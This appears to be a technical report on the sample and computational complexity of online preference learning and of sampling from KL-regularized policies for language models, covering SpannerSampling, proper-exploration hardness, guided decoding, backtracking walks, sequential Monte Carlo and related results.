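The proof uses a single prompt with one good response hidden among many worthless ones. A null response has almost all of the base probability, the hidden response y* has the small remainder q, and the others have none. The reward is 1 for y* and 0 for every other response. The feature vector of y* is a unit vector θ* in a random direction, and all other feature vectors are zero. Setting q to the larger of 1/C* and exp(−1/(2β)) makes the optimal value at least 1/2, so a policy that rarely returns y* falls short of the optimal value by more than 1/4.

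The learner could guess a response and request its reward, but each guess finds y* with probability only 1/(Y − 1). Drawing from the base policy returns y* with probability q. With the strong oracle, the learner can also try a parameter vector θ, which multiplies the odds of y* by exp(⟨θ, θ*⟩/β). This helps only if θ points toward θ*, and in d dimensions a random direction has an inner product with θ* above β with probability at most exp(−β²d/2). Until y* appears, the learner sees only null responses and zero rewards, which give it almost no guidance for its next attempt.

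The problem is hard only because the learner must search for the one nonzero feature vector. If it could list the feature vectors, it would need only a single reward request.

At β = 0.25, exp(1/(2β)) is 7.4, so the theorem is weak for the toy problem, but at β = 0.05 it is about 22,000. The informal version in the paper's introduction has exp(1/β) instead. The same construction gives this larger term if the learner must come within β/4 of the optimal value. Then q can be as small as exp(−1/β), because the optimal value is still about β·log 2, provided there are at least several times 1/β responses.

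The lower bound can be extended to lower dimensions than the term exp(β²d/2) suggests. That term is only about 167 with 4,096 features and β = 0.05, but averaging over random directions θ* removes most of this limit. The strong oracle returns y* with probability at most 2q·exp(⟨θ, θ*⟩/β), and the average of this bound over θ* is at most 2q·exp(1/(2β²d)). If d is at least 1/β², which is 400 here, the average is at most 3.3q. The lower bound is then of order min{exp(1/(2β)), C*}, or 22,000 if C* is at least that large.

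### The same example for greedy sampling

A version with two responses helps answer a question that Wu and colleagues left open, whether greedy sampling must have regret exponential in 1/β. Suppose the hidden response has base probability e^(−1/β), and the learner chooses between two candidate rewards, the true one and one that is zero everywhere. Both candidates fit the data equally well until the hidden response appears. A learner that breaks ties in favor of the zero reward keeps playing the base policy and incurs regret of about β·log 2 per round. If each comparison contains two base draws, the expected regret before the hidden response first appears is about 0.35·β·e^(1/β), or about 760 at β = 0.1. The worst-case regret of greedy sampling must therefore include a factor of e^(1/β), apart from powers of β.

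An optimistic learner would give the untested response a high reward and aim to play it about half the time, so it would need few labels. But if it can draw only from the base policy, rejection sampling takes about 11,000 draws per response at β = 0.1. The number of draws grows exponentially in 1/β, as the number of labels would without optimism.

### Labeling only informative pairs

SpannerSampling, Foster and colleagues' algorithm, uses many draws to keep the number of labels small. It uses only the weak oracle, which samples from the base policy. Its first phase collects a "spanner", a small set of labeled pairs whose feature differences cover the important directions.

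1. For each new prompt, draw a pair of responses from the base policy.
2. Compute the pair's novelty, √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), the norm that Xiong and colleagues use in their search for an enhancer. Here v is the difference between the two feature vectors, and Σ starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix and accumulates vvᵀ for labeled pairs only.
3. If the novelty exceeds a threshold ν, request both rewards, add the pair to the spanner and go to the next prompt.
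4. Otherwise discard the pair and draw another, up to T_span pairs for the prompt.

Each labeled pair multiplies the determinant of Σ by at least 1 + ν². The determinant can grow only polynomially with the number of labeled pairs, so the spanner contains at most about d/ν² pairs, up to a logarithmic factor. This limit does not depend on how many pairs the learner draws and discards.

Suppose each response in the toy problem has its own feature, Σ starts as the identity matrix, and ν = 0.5. Under the base policy, 16% of pairs consist of A and B, while only 2% contain C and a different response. After the learner labels four pairs of A and B, the novelty of another such pair falls from 1.41 to 0.47, which is below ν, so it stops labeling them. A pair of A and C still has novelty 1.25. The learner therefore draws about 50 pairs for each one it labels, since it now requests rewards only when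 C appears.

Research on linear bandits uses a stronger kind of spanner, which covers every possible response. Foster and colleagues use one that covers most of what the optimal policy would return, because finding every unusual response would require too much computation. After the first phase, for most prompts, a random pair of responses from the base policy has novelty above ν with probability at most 1/T_span, up to logarithmic factors. Replacing one of the two responses with a draw from the optimal policy raises this probability by at most a factor of C_cov, so T_span must grow in proportion to C_cov.

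### Truncating the uncertain rewards

The second phase resembles greedy sampling. In each round the learner fits θ̂ by least squares to all observed reward differences, draws y′ from the base policy, and then draws y from

π̄(y|x,y′) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(g(y,y′)/β).

Here g(y,y′) is the estimated reward difference ⟨θ̂, φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′)⟩ if the pair's novelty is at most ν, and zero otherwise. The learner draws y with SoftmaxSampler, the rejection sampler described earlier, and requests both rewards. At the end it randomly picks one of the policies from this phase to return.

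Truncation treats a response that the spanner does not cover as if it were just as good as y′. In the toy problem, suppose y′ is A, the estimate for B is correct and C is still uncertain. The learner then returns A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.571, 0.422 and 0.006, so it returns C even less often than the base policy does. KL-UCB would instead raise C's reward because C is uncertain. SpannerSampling's first phase therefore has to find rare good responses, and its second phase improves the estimate among responses that the spanner covers.

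Truncation limits the number of draws. The learner sets ν = β/s, where s is a high-probability bound on the estimation error √((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ*)) and θ* now denotes the true parameter. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, every reward difference kept after truncation is off by at most ν·s = β. The exponential divides reward differences by β, so each weight is off by a factor of at most e.

To bound the ratio of π̄ to the base policy, multiply its numerator and its normalizing constant by exp(r(y′)/β).

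- The numerator becomes at most e times the larger of exp(r(y)/β) and exp(r(y′)/β), because the truncated difference replaces either the true difference or zero.
- The normalizing constant becomes at least 1/e times the part of Z that comes from responses the spanner covers. If the optimal policy gives those responses at least half of its probability, this part is at least Z/2.

Since exp(r(y)/β)/Z is the ratio of the optimal policy to the base policy, it is at most C_cov. Therefore

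π̄(y|x,y′)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ 2e²·C_cov ≈ 14.8·C_cov.

The bound depends on the coverage of the *optimal* policy, even when the learner's reward estimate is poor. Plain Gibbs sampling has no such guarantee. Suppose every response has true reward 0, so that C_cov = 1, but the learner wrongly estimates a reward of 1 for a response with base probability one in a million. At β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy for this estimate gives that response about 21,600 times its base probability, and exact rejection sampling needs about that many draws on average. The spanner will almost certainly not cover the response, so truncation removes the false reward.

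Truncation also improves the regret bound. Because the surviving errors are at most β, Foster and colleagues can replace the exponential in the regret with a quadratic approximation. The regret is then at most 1/β times the mean squared error on pairs drawn from the learner's own policy, up to small terms for responses and prompts that the spanner misses. The greedy proofs needed a factor exponential in 1/β to bound one policy's error by another's, but this bound avoids that factor because the learner measures the error under its own policy.

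### The price in labels and draws

For rewards between 0 and R, and hiding constants and logarithms in Õ, the guarantee for SpannerSampling (Theorem 3.1) is

T_data = Õ(R²/β)·d²·log²(1/δ)/min{ε, β},

T_comp = Õ(C_cov·R²/β²)·T_data².

The gap ε is an average over the random choice of the returned policy. The number of labels does not depend on C_cov, and when ε is at most β, it grows like d²/(βε), compared with d²/ε² for XPO. KL-UCB has a similar rate, but it needs the exact policy improvement oracle.

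Because SpannerSampling does not produce a trained model, every response from the returned policy takes Õ(C_cov) further draws from the base policy.

The bound on T_comp is polynomial but very large. For d = 3, β = 0.25, ε = 0.01 and the toy problem's C_cov of 25.9, the algorithm requests about 3,600 rewards and makes about five billion draws, ignoring constants and logarithms. Nearly all the draws occur in the first phase, which may examine about 93,000 pairs for each of about 58,000 prompts. The second phase takes about 93,000 draws. The upper and lower bounds agree on the dependence on C_cov but not on the other quantities, and Foster and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could reduce the dependence on those quantities.

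The algorithm uses about R²/β² times as many prompts as labels. Unlabeled prompts are usually easy to obtain, so this is a minor drawback, but the algorithm would not suit a specialized task with only a few hundred prompts.

### Exploring only with policies from the class

SpannerSampling requests rewards for responses that no single linear softmax policy would generate, because it discards most draws from the base model and truncates the reward. Foster and colleagues call an algorithm "proper" if every response whose reward it requests is drawn directly from some policy in the class. Online DPO, XPO and greedy sampling with linear rewards are proper. So is any method that chooses each exploration policy by minimizing a loss over the class, whatever the loss.

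Their Theorem 4.1 rules out efficient proper exploration, assuming the randomized exponential time hypothesis. This widely used conjecture says that no randomized algorithm can decide whether a logical formula with n clauses of three literals each is satisfiable in time 2^(o(n)). Under this hypothesis, no proper algorithm can achieve both

- T_data polynomial in d, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ, and
- T_comp and running time polynomial in d, e^(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ.

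The result holds even with the strong oracle, and the returned policy need not belong to the class. SpannerSampling meets both requirements because C_cov is at most e^(1/β) when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The proof turns a fast proper algorithm into a fast solver for Max-k-DNF. An instance of this problem has d true-or-false variables and m clauses, each of which requires particular values for up to k variables. The task is to satisfy as many clauses as possible.

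The corresponding learning problem has one response for each clause and a null response. The clause responses split a total base probability of e^(−1/β) equally, and the null response has the rest. A clause's feature vector has 1/k for each variable the clause requires to be true, −1/k for each variable it requires to be false, and 0 everywhere else. For example, the clause "x₁ is true and x₂ is false" has the features (1/2, −1/2, 0, …). The parameters lie between −1 and 1, and the true parameter vector is an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible.

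A satisfied clause scores 1, so its weight exp(1/β) exactly offsets the factor e^(−1/β) in its base probability. A violated clause scores at most 1 − 1/k, so for small enough β it contributes almost nothing. A policy in the class can therefore return clauses with substantial probability only if the signs of its parameters satisfy many of them, which means that finding a good exploration policy requires nearly solving the Max-k-DNF problem.

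The solver does not have the best assignment, so it cannot compute the rewards that the learning algorithm requests. It returns 0 for every request, which is correct for the null response.

- The algorithm almost never requests the reward of a clause. Then nearly all its answers are correct, and its guarantee forces the final policy to return clauses often. The signs of that policy's parameters give a good assignment.
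- At some point the algorithm explores with a policy that returns clauses with probability above 1/(4·T_data). The signs of that policy's parameters already satisfy a fraction of the clauses of order 1/T_data.

In both cases the solver finds an approximate solution that is useful only if T_data is small, so the theorem does not exclude proper algorithms that use many labels. In the hard instances 1/β is of order (log d)³, so a running time polynomial in e^(1/β) is much shorter than the exponential time that the hypothesis implies.

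The theorem answers a question that Xie and colleagues raised about XPO. XPO needs few labels if it minimizes its loss exactly, so under the hypothesis no polynomial-time method can minimize that loss exactly for every linear softmax problem. This holds even if the running time may also be polynomial in the number of responses, so the problem remains hard when the learner can list them all. Gradient training on XPO's loss may still work well on ordinary problems.

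The crucial restriction is that a proper learner may not discard draws. In the hard instances, a learner that may discard them can draw about e^(1/β) responses from the base policy, ignore the null ones, and request the reward of a clause. Without noise, each such reward gives a linear equation in the unknown parameters, and at most d suitable clauses determine all the rewards. A proper learner that uses the same base draws must also request a reward for every null response. Foster and colleagues present the theorem as a limit on training-time methods, but it does not rule out combining a trained policy with a filter that selects which draws to label, because that combination isn't proper.

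| Algorithm | Labels | Draws during learning | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | At least min{C_cov, e^(1/β)} in the worst case | Same as labels | Labels, when coverage is poor |
| XPO | d²/ε² | Same order as labels | Exact minimization of its loss |
| SpannerSampling | d²/(βε) for ε ≤ β | C_cov·T_data²/β² | Draws, both in learning and in use |

### Where the bounds apply

The upper bound relies on linear rewards with fixed features. SpannerSampling uses these features to measure novelty, and its error bound assumes that they do not change during training. Foster and colleagues expect an extension to classes with bounded eluder dimension to be fairly straightforward, but they do not know how to handle realistic classes such as transformers, for which even fitting the policy to the data might require another oracle.

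The coverage lower bound also depends on what the oracle reveals. Foster and colleagues warn that it might be harder to prove if the learner saw the probabilities of responses too. In the hidden-response problem, exact probabilities from the strong oracle would in fact break the bound. The probability of the null response under π_θ is

(1 − q)/(1 − q + q·exp(⟨θ, θ*⟩/β)),

so one call reveals q and each further call reveals one inner product with θ*. After d more calls in different directions, the learner knows θ* and can ask the oracle for a policy that returns y* almost every time. Probabilities from the weak oracle give no such help, because the base policy does not depend on θ*. The theorem on proper exploration, by contrast, holds even if the strong oracle reveals probabilities.

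Both lower bounds concern worst-case problems with a single prompt. Real responses share features, so labels on common responses often help predict the reward of rare ones. This can make informative responses much easier to find, but exact selection from the base policy still requires C_cov draws for the worst prompt.

To use comparisons instead of numerical rewards, SpannerSampling replaces least squares with the logistic loss from the Bradley-Terry model. Foster and colleagues state that the number of labels then grows by a factor of e^R, where R is the reward range. This factor is about 2.7 when R = 1 and about 22,000 when R = 10. It arises because the logistic function σ is flat at large reward differences, which also raises the number of comparisons in Xiong and colleagues' bound.

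### Later work on coverage

Later papers mostly still use coverage but change how they measure it or what they count. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses it to explain how pre-training makes post-training possible. C_cov is a maximum over prompts, so the worst-covered prompt determines it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) uses an average instead. For plain reward, it shows that the smallest coverage coefficient of any optimal policy is the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the base probability of the set of best responses. If p is 0.5 for 99% of prompts and 0.0001 for the rest, the average is about 102, while the maximum is 10,000.

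*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) extends the lower bounds to a learner that has the base model as an oracle and receives a reward for each complete response. It proves that, in the worst case, the number of reward queries needed grows exponentially with the response length. This number includes queries to a learned reward model, which need no human labels, so the barrier is computational even when a modest number of samples is enough to learn the reward model.

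*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) applies the novelty measure to real language models. It uses a model's internal representations as feature vectors and selects the responses that differ most from those already chosen, through the same kind of matrix calculation as in the spanner. It reports significant improvements from this selection, and also adds the novelty score as a bonus during reinforcement learning. These results support choosing responses by novelty, but the guarantees for SpannerSampling do not apply here, because a language model's representations change as it trains and its reward need not be linear in them.

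*The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) challenges the generality of the lower bounds by keeping the feedback fixed and varying how the learner may use the generator. Its results agree with those of Foster and colleagues where the two kinds of access overlap. However, it finds that the probability of reaching good responses by ordinary generation is the governing quantity only for learners without resets, meaning those that cannot restart generation from a prefix of their choice. A learner that can intervene partway through a response may therefore be able to avoid the need for coverage of whole responses.

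## Sampling token by token

Rejection sampling on whole responses generates every token of a response before accepting or rejecting it. A language model can pause after any token, so a sampler with a measure of how promising each partial response is could use it to guide the choice of the next token.

### The value of a prefix

Let p be a prefix, meaning the first few tokens of a response, and let pa be the same prefix followed by the token a. For a reward function f, define

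V(p) = E_ref[exp(f(y)/β) | y begins with p] and Q(p) = β·log V(p).

V(p) is the average Gibbs weight of the responses the base policy generates from the prefix p. Q(p) is the regularized value of the prefix. V equals the normalizing constant Z for the empty prefix and exp(f(y)/β) for a complete response y.

The Gibbs policy gives the responses that begin with p a total probability of π_ref(p)·V(p)/Z, where π_ref(p) is the probability that a base response begins with p. Dividing the total for pa by the total for p gives the probability of the next token:

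π_f(a|p) = π_ref(a|p)·V(pa)/V(p) = π_ref(a|p)·exp((Q(pa) − Q(p))/β).

V(p) is the same for every next token, so the sampler can multiply each token's base probability by exp(Q(pa)/β) and normalize over the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary instead of over 10^470 responses. Doing this H times produces an exact draw from the Gibbs policy. This report calls the method guided decoding. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the baseline for its own sampler.

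### Two tokens

Suppose a response has two tokens, each either G (good) or P (plain). The base policy independently makes each token G with probability 0.1, and each G adds 0.5 to the reward. At β = 0.25, each G multiplies the Gibbs weight by e² ≈ 7.39, so the average weight per token is 0.9 + 0.1 × 7.39 ≈ 1.64. The prefix values are V(G) = 7.39 × 1.64 ≈ 12.1 and V(P) ≈ 1.64, and Z = 1.64² ≈ 2.69. The Gibbs policy therefore writes G first with probability 0.1 × 12.1/2.69 ≈ 0.451, which is 4.51 times the base probability. The same ratio applies to the second token.

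The response GG has 4.51² ≈ 20.3 times its base probability, and this ratio is C_cov. Rejection sampling on whole responses needs 20.3 responses on average, or about 41 tokens. Rejection sampling one token at a time needs an average of 4.51 draws per token, or about 9 tokens in total. For a response of ten such tokens, the first method needs about 3.5 million responses, while the second needs about 45 tokens.

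The token-level coverage coefficient, C_tok, is the largest ratio π_opt(a|p)/π_ref(a|p) over all prefixes p and next tokens a. C_cov is at most C_tok^H, and equals it here. But the reward in the ten-token version ranges up to 5. If rewards are between 0 and 1, C_cov is at most e^(1/β), so it can grow exponentially with length only if β shrinks roughly like 1/H.

C_tok can exceed C_cov, although Rohatgi and colleagues state that it never does. Suppose the base policy starts with L or R equally often. Every response that starts with R has reward 1, while a response that starts with L has reward 1 if the next token is a particular one with base probability 0.01, and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.25, C_cov is 1.9, but the ratio for that rare token after L is about 36. This has little effect on the average amount of computation, because the Gibbs policy starts with L less than 3% of the time.

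### Where the values come from

C_tok measures how hard sampling is once the prefix values are known. Finding those values can be as hard as the original problem. Suppose a response is a string of 20 bits, the base policy is uniform, and one secret string has reward 1 while all others have reward 0. C_tok is below 2 for every β, since each correct bit at most doubles the value of the prefix. But someone who can only test complete strings needs about 524,000 guesses on average to find the secret string.

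Trainers usually estimate V by regression. They sample completions of many prefixes from the base policy, compute exp(f/β) for each finished response, and fit a function V̂ that predicts this number from the prefix. Papers on language models call such a function a process verifier or process reward model. The regression needs no human labels, because the learner can evaluate its own reward estimate f. But, as with estimates of Z, a sample that misses rare responses can make V̂ too low.

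### How errors compound

Suppose V̂(p) is within a factor of 1 + ε of V(p) for every prefix. Guided decoding with V̂ then draws the next token from the correct distribution reweighted by V̂(pa)/V(pa). The logarithm of this factor lies between −log(1 + ε) and log(1 + ε). By the integral formula used earlier for greedy regret, the reweighting adds a KL divergence of at most ½·log²(1 + ε) per token. KL divergences add up over tokens, so

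oracle error ≤ (H/2)·log²(1 + ε).

For this bound to guarantee an oracle error of 1/t in round one million with 100-token responses, ε would have to be about 0.00014.

Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the error grows with H. The base policy generates a, b or c with equal probability, and the target is uniform over strings without c. If V̂ overestimates the value of every prefix that ends in a by 10%, guided decoding generates a with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. The total variation distance from the target is about 0.19 over 100 tokens, 0.55 over 1,000 and 0.98 over 10,000.

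In their other example, tokens are 0 or 1 with equal base probability, the reward is the fraction of ones, and β = 1/H. The Gibbs policy writes 1 with probability 0.731. Suppose V̂ is one token late, so that V̂(pa) = V(p) for every prefix p and next token a. Then V̂(pa) is always within a factor of 2 of the true V(pa), but it is the same for both possible next tokens. Guided decoding therefore reproduces the base policy, whose regret is 0.12 at every length.

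Errors compound this way only if V̂ is inconsistent from one prefix to the next. If V̂ is the exact value function of some other reward, guided decoding samples exactly from that reward's Gibbs policy, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that the error does not grow with H. A value function fitted by regression usually lacks this consistency.

### Walking back up the tree

In the example with the late V̂, the information needed to choose a token arrives one token too late. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let the sampler delete tokens. Their algorithm, VGB, treats prefixes as nodes of a tree, with the empty prefix at the root and the complete responses at the leaves. Each step from a prefix p works as follows.

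1. With probability ½, stay at p.
2. Otherwise, choose between deleting the last token, with weight V̂(p), and adding a token a, with weight π_ref(a|p)·V̂(pa).

The walk can only add a token at the root and only delete one at a leaf. V̂ is the exact weight exp(f/β) for a complete response.

This corrects errors because the walk chooses among the edges at its current node in proportion to their weights, where the edge between p and pa has weight π_ref(pa)·V̂(pa). In the long run, such a walk spends time at each node in proportion to the total weight of that node's edges. A leaf y has only one edge, with weight π_ref(y)·exp(f(y)/β), so the walk visits complete responses in exactly the Gibbs proportions, whatever the errors in V̂ at shorter prefixes.

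Suppose that in the two-token example, V̂ is twice the true value at the prefix G. Guided decoding then picks G first with probability 0.62 instead of the correct 0.45. The walk also moves to G too often, but it goes back from G with probability ⅔, compared with ½ from P. In the long run, 45% of its visits to complete responses are to ones that start with G.

The main theorem assumes that V̂ is within a factor of 1 + ε at every prefix and exact at the leaves. After about H²·(1 + ε)⁴·log(1/δ) steps, up to logarithmic factors, the walk is at a leaf with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). Given that it is at a leaf, its distribution is within total variation distance δ of the Gibbs policy. An analogous result bounds the regret by βδ. The factor H² appears even with exact values, because the weight for deleting a token then equals the total weight for adding one. A walk that moves up or down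 with equal probability takes about H² steps to cross H levels. Repeating the walk until it ends at a leaf brings the total to about H³, but a longer stay at each leaf reduces this to about H². Each step requires either evaluating V̂ for the whole vocabulary or making about C_tok draws from the base model.

The accuracy of the values now affects only the running time, and ε may stay constant as responses get longer. Because of the fourth power, the running time is still sensitive to errors. An error of u in Q corresponds to a factor of e^(u/β) in V, so it multiplies the number of steps by e^(4u/β). At β = 0.25, this is a factor of 5 for an error of 0.1 and about 3,000 for an error of 0.5. For rewards between 0 and 1, a V̂ that assigns e^(1/(2β)) to every incomplete prefix is off by at most that factor. The bound is then about H²·e^(2/β), which is worse than the e^(1/β) draws of ordinary rejection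 sampling.

A fitted V̂ may also be badly wrong at a few prefixes, a case the theorem does not cover. A second theorem requires only that V̂/V and V/V̂ each average at most 1 + ε over prefixes from the Gibbs policy, at every length, and it does not need exact weights at the leaves. The number of steps rises to about H⁵·(1 + ε)⁶/δ⁴, and the guarantee is weaker. Outside a set of responses with total Gibbs probability at most δ, the sampler outputs each response with probability at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) times its Gibbs probability. This guarantee does not bound the regularized regret.

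Even this average condition is hard to verify. Rohatgi and colleagues show that some more natural conditions are not enough for any efficient algorithm to succeed: a small average relative error under the base policy, a small additive error in V̂, or a small mean squared error in Q̂. Regression on base completions mainly controls these kinds of error, so a low training loss does not show that the theorem applies.

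### Tests of the backtracking walk

The experiments use yes-or-no constraints on responses instead of a reward learned from human preferences. With a trained value function on the a-b-c problem, VGB had a lower KL divergence from the target than guided decoding, and the advantage grew with length. In another test, a small transformer trained on strings of balanced brackets had to complete an unusual prefix. No setting of block-by-block best-of-n or block-by-block rejection sampling beat VGB on both accuracy and diversity.

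A test with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model gave mixed results. The model had to write valid test cases for a Python function, and the samplers' outputs were compared with the target distribution. VGB's error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 69.8, compared with 92.2 for guided decoding, a gap of about two standard errors. The two methods did about equally well on the types of object in the test cases and on the number of distinct ones. When the same model had to write sentences without the letter "e", a language model judged VGB's sentences more coherent over a broad range of settings.

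These gains mostly required extra computation. To save time, the experiments stopped the walk at the first leaf it reached, a shortcut the theorem does not cover. In the two-token example with G overrated, the first leaf starts with G 52% of the time, so stopping there removes only a little more than half the error.

### Many partial responses at once

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects errors by comparing partial responses with each other. It keeps N prefixes, extends each by one token from the base model, and gives each extension the weight V̂(pa)/V̂(p). It then draws N prefixes from this weighted set, so promising ones multiply and poor ones disappear. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that the output's total variation distance from the Gibbs policy is at most

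H·√(C_tok·(1 + D)/N),

where D is the largest chi-squared divergence from the true to the estimated distribution over prefixes of any one length. Like the second theorem for VGB, this allows large errors at rare prefixes. The N extensions can also run in parallel, so the method takes about H rounds.

Under the bound, reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many prefixes. The number of steps VGB needs grows only logarithmically as the error shrinks, although this result requires a stricter assumption. With perfect values, guided decoding is exact with a single prefix, but ordinary sequential Monte Carlo still needs at least on the order of √H prefixes. Golowich, Chen and colleagues fix this by adding a rejection step.

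They also tested whether C_tok and the accuracy of V̂ predict the sampling error. Both did in a task where a model with one prompt had to imitate the same model with another prompt. On competition mathematics problems, sequential Monte Carlo with 32 prefixes beat best-of-32 on most problems, but a more accurate V̂ was not associated with more correct answers. The theory covers only how well the method samples, not whether the answers are correct.

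*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) assumes that the Bellman error, the mismatch between V̂(p) and the average of V̂ over the next token, is of order 1/H. Sequential Monte Carlo then runs in time polynomial in H. The assumption is natural because H mismatches by a factor of 1 + 1/H multiply to less than e, which keeps V̂ within a constant factor of V. The paper also analyses a Metropolis-Hastings method, which proposes responses by guided decoding and accepts or rejects each so that the errors cancel in the long run. Its running time grows like H³ and only logarithmically with the required accuracy.

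### Training while sampling

*The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2026) largely settles whether any sampler can beat the H² of the backtracking walk, a question open since 2010. In the paper's model, the sampler can query the probability that a response from the target begins with any given prefix. The answers are correct within a constant factor, and exact for complete responses. For the Gibbs policy, each answer requires one evaluation of V̂ and one of the base model, and the unknown constant Z does not affect the paper's algorithm.

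Any algorithm that guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.1 provably needs at least about H²/log²H queries, even with only two possible tokens. In the hard cases, the first token of the target has a bias that the approximate answers can hide, and finding the bias's direction takes nearly H² queries. Exact answers would allow perfect sampling with about H queries. Constant-factor errors in the values therefore increase the number of queries needed by almost a factor of H, and the improved backtracking walk is close to optimal.

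Test-time training updates the model while it works on a single problem, to try to improve its results. AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, used reinforcement learning in this way. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi represent the model's architecture by a known class of M candidate distributions, one of which is the target.

1. Generate a response token by token from the average of the remaining candidates.
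2. If the answer for some prefix is much larger than the average candidate's probability for it, stop and discard every candidate whose probability is too small to fit the answer. This removes at least half of them.
3. Repeat until such stops are rare, then use rejection sampling to correct the complete responses.

At most log₂M halvings can occur. A refined version continues from the prefix where it stopped and abandons unpromising prefixes early. For a fixed vocabulary, it needs about H·√(log M) queries, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000-token responses and 2^1000 candidates, H·√(log M) is about 26,000, compared with a million for H².

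The updates reduce the number of queries but not necessarily the computation, because the algorithm must go through all M candidates. The theorem also assumes that the sampler can compute any candidate's prefix probabilities without a query. A learner in online RLHF knows its reward estimate and so has a formula for its target, but it cannot compute the target's prefix probabilities. To use the theorem, it would need a class of token-level models that contains the target.

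### Learning the values from rewards

The samplers above take V̂ as given. In contrast, the multi-turn algorithm of Foster and colleagues, MTSS (MultiTurnSpannerSampling), learns what it needs from rewards on complete responses. It assumes that the optimal policy is an autoregressive softmax policy,

π_opt(a|p) ∝ π_ref(a|p)·exp(⟨θ_h, φ_h(pa)⟩/β),

where h is the position of the token a, θ_h is an unknown parameter vector for that position, and φ_h is a known feature vector of dimension d. By the factorization above, this means that Q(pa) is linear in the features, apart from a term that does not depend on a.

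MTSS works backward from the last token to the first. At each position it collects a small set of informative prefixes, as SpannerSampling does with pairs of responses, and fits θ_h. To do this, it must be able to restart the base model from any prefix it has already seen.

Working backward helps because the policy for later tokens reveals the value of a prefix. If π_opt completes p to a response y, the Gibbs formula gives

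Q(p) = r(y) − β·log(π_opt(y|p)/π_ref(y|p)).

The right-hand side is the same for every completion. In the two-token example, completing G with another G gives 1 − 0.25 × log 4.51 ≈ 0.62, and completing it with P gives 0.5 − 0.25 × log 0.61 ≈ 0.62. Given the later policy, a learner can therefore estimate Q(p) without averaging exp(r/β) over enough samples to include rare completions.

By Theorem 5.1, MTSS returns a policy within ε of the optimal value with probability at least 1 − δ. It requests a number of rewards polynomial in d, H, 1/ε, log(1/δ) and the size of the parameters. It draws a number of tokens polynomial in C_tok and the number of rewards, so C_cov does not appear in the token bound. Neither count depends on vocabulary size, so a "token" could be a whole sentence or a step in a proof. Foster and colleagues describe the theorem as a proof of concept, since its polynomials are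 much larger than those for SpannerSampling.

The result depends on the assumption about the optimal policy. That assumption holds in the two-token example, where Q(p) is the reward so far plus a constant for each position. It can fail even for linear rewards, as the earlier comparison of whole-response and token-level policies showed, because it requires the features of a prefix to contain the relevant facts about its possible continuations. In the secret-string problem, the features would have to indicate whether the bits so far were correct.

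Foster and colleagues call the assumption fairly minimal, and it is reasonable for a learner that must produce a token-level model anyway. But the theorem requires fixed, known features of moderate dimension that fit the optimal policy exactly at every prefix, which is a stronger condition than having a good model of that form. A pre-trained model's internal representations may come close, since predicting text requires some anticipation of what follows, but they were not trained to predict the future value of an unknown reward.

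### Inside an online loop

None of these results bounds cumulative regret in an online preference-learning loop. MTSS comes closest, because it chooses which rewards to request as it learns, but Theorem 5.1 is about numerical rewards and the gap of the final policy. The results on VGB, sequential Monte Carlo, Metropolis-Hastings and test-time training are about sampling from a single fixed target.

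Combining VGB with greedy sampling would still give a regret bound if V̂ stayed within a constant factor of the correct value at every prefix in every round, which ordinary regression does not guarantee. In round t the target is the Gibbs policy of the current estimate f̂_t. The learner can evaluate f̂_t on any complete response, so the walk has exact weights at its leaves. Setting δ = 1/t keeps the oracle error within the allowed 1/t and adds only a factor of order log t to the number of steps. If the second response in each comparison comes from the base policy, regret then grows logarithmically, up to the usual logarithmic factors.

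The learner would not have to refit V̂ in every round. If two successive reward estimates differ by at most u on every response, each V(p) changes by a factor of at most e^(u/β), or about 1.22 for u = 0.05 and β = 0.25. The walk can keep using the old values for incomplete prefixes as long as it uses the new reward at the leaves, though it then takes some extra steps. Guided decoding with exact but outdated values would instead sample from the previous round's Gibbs policy.
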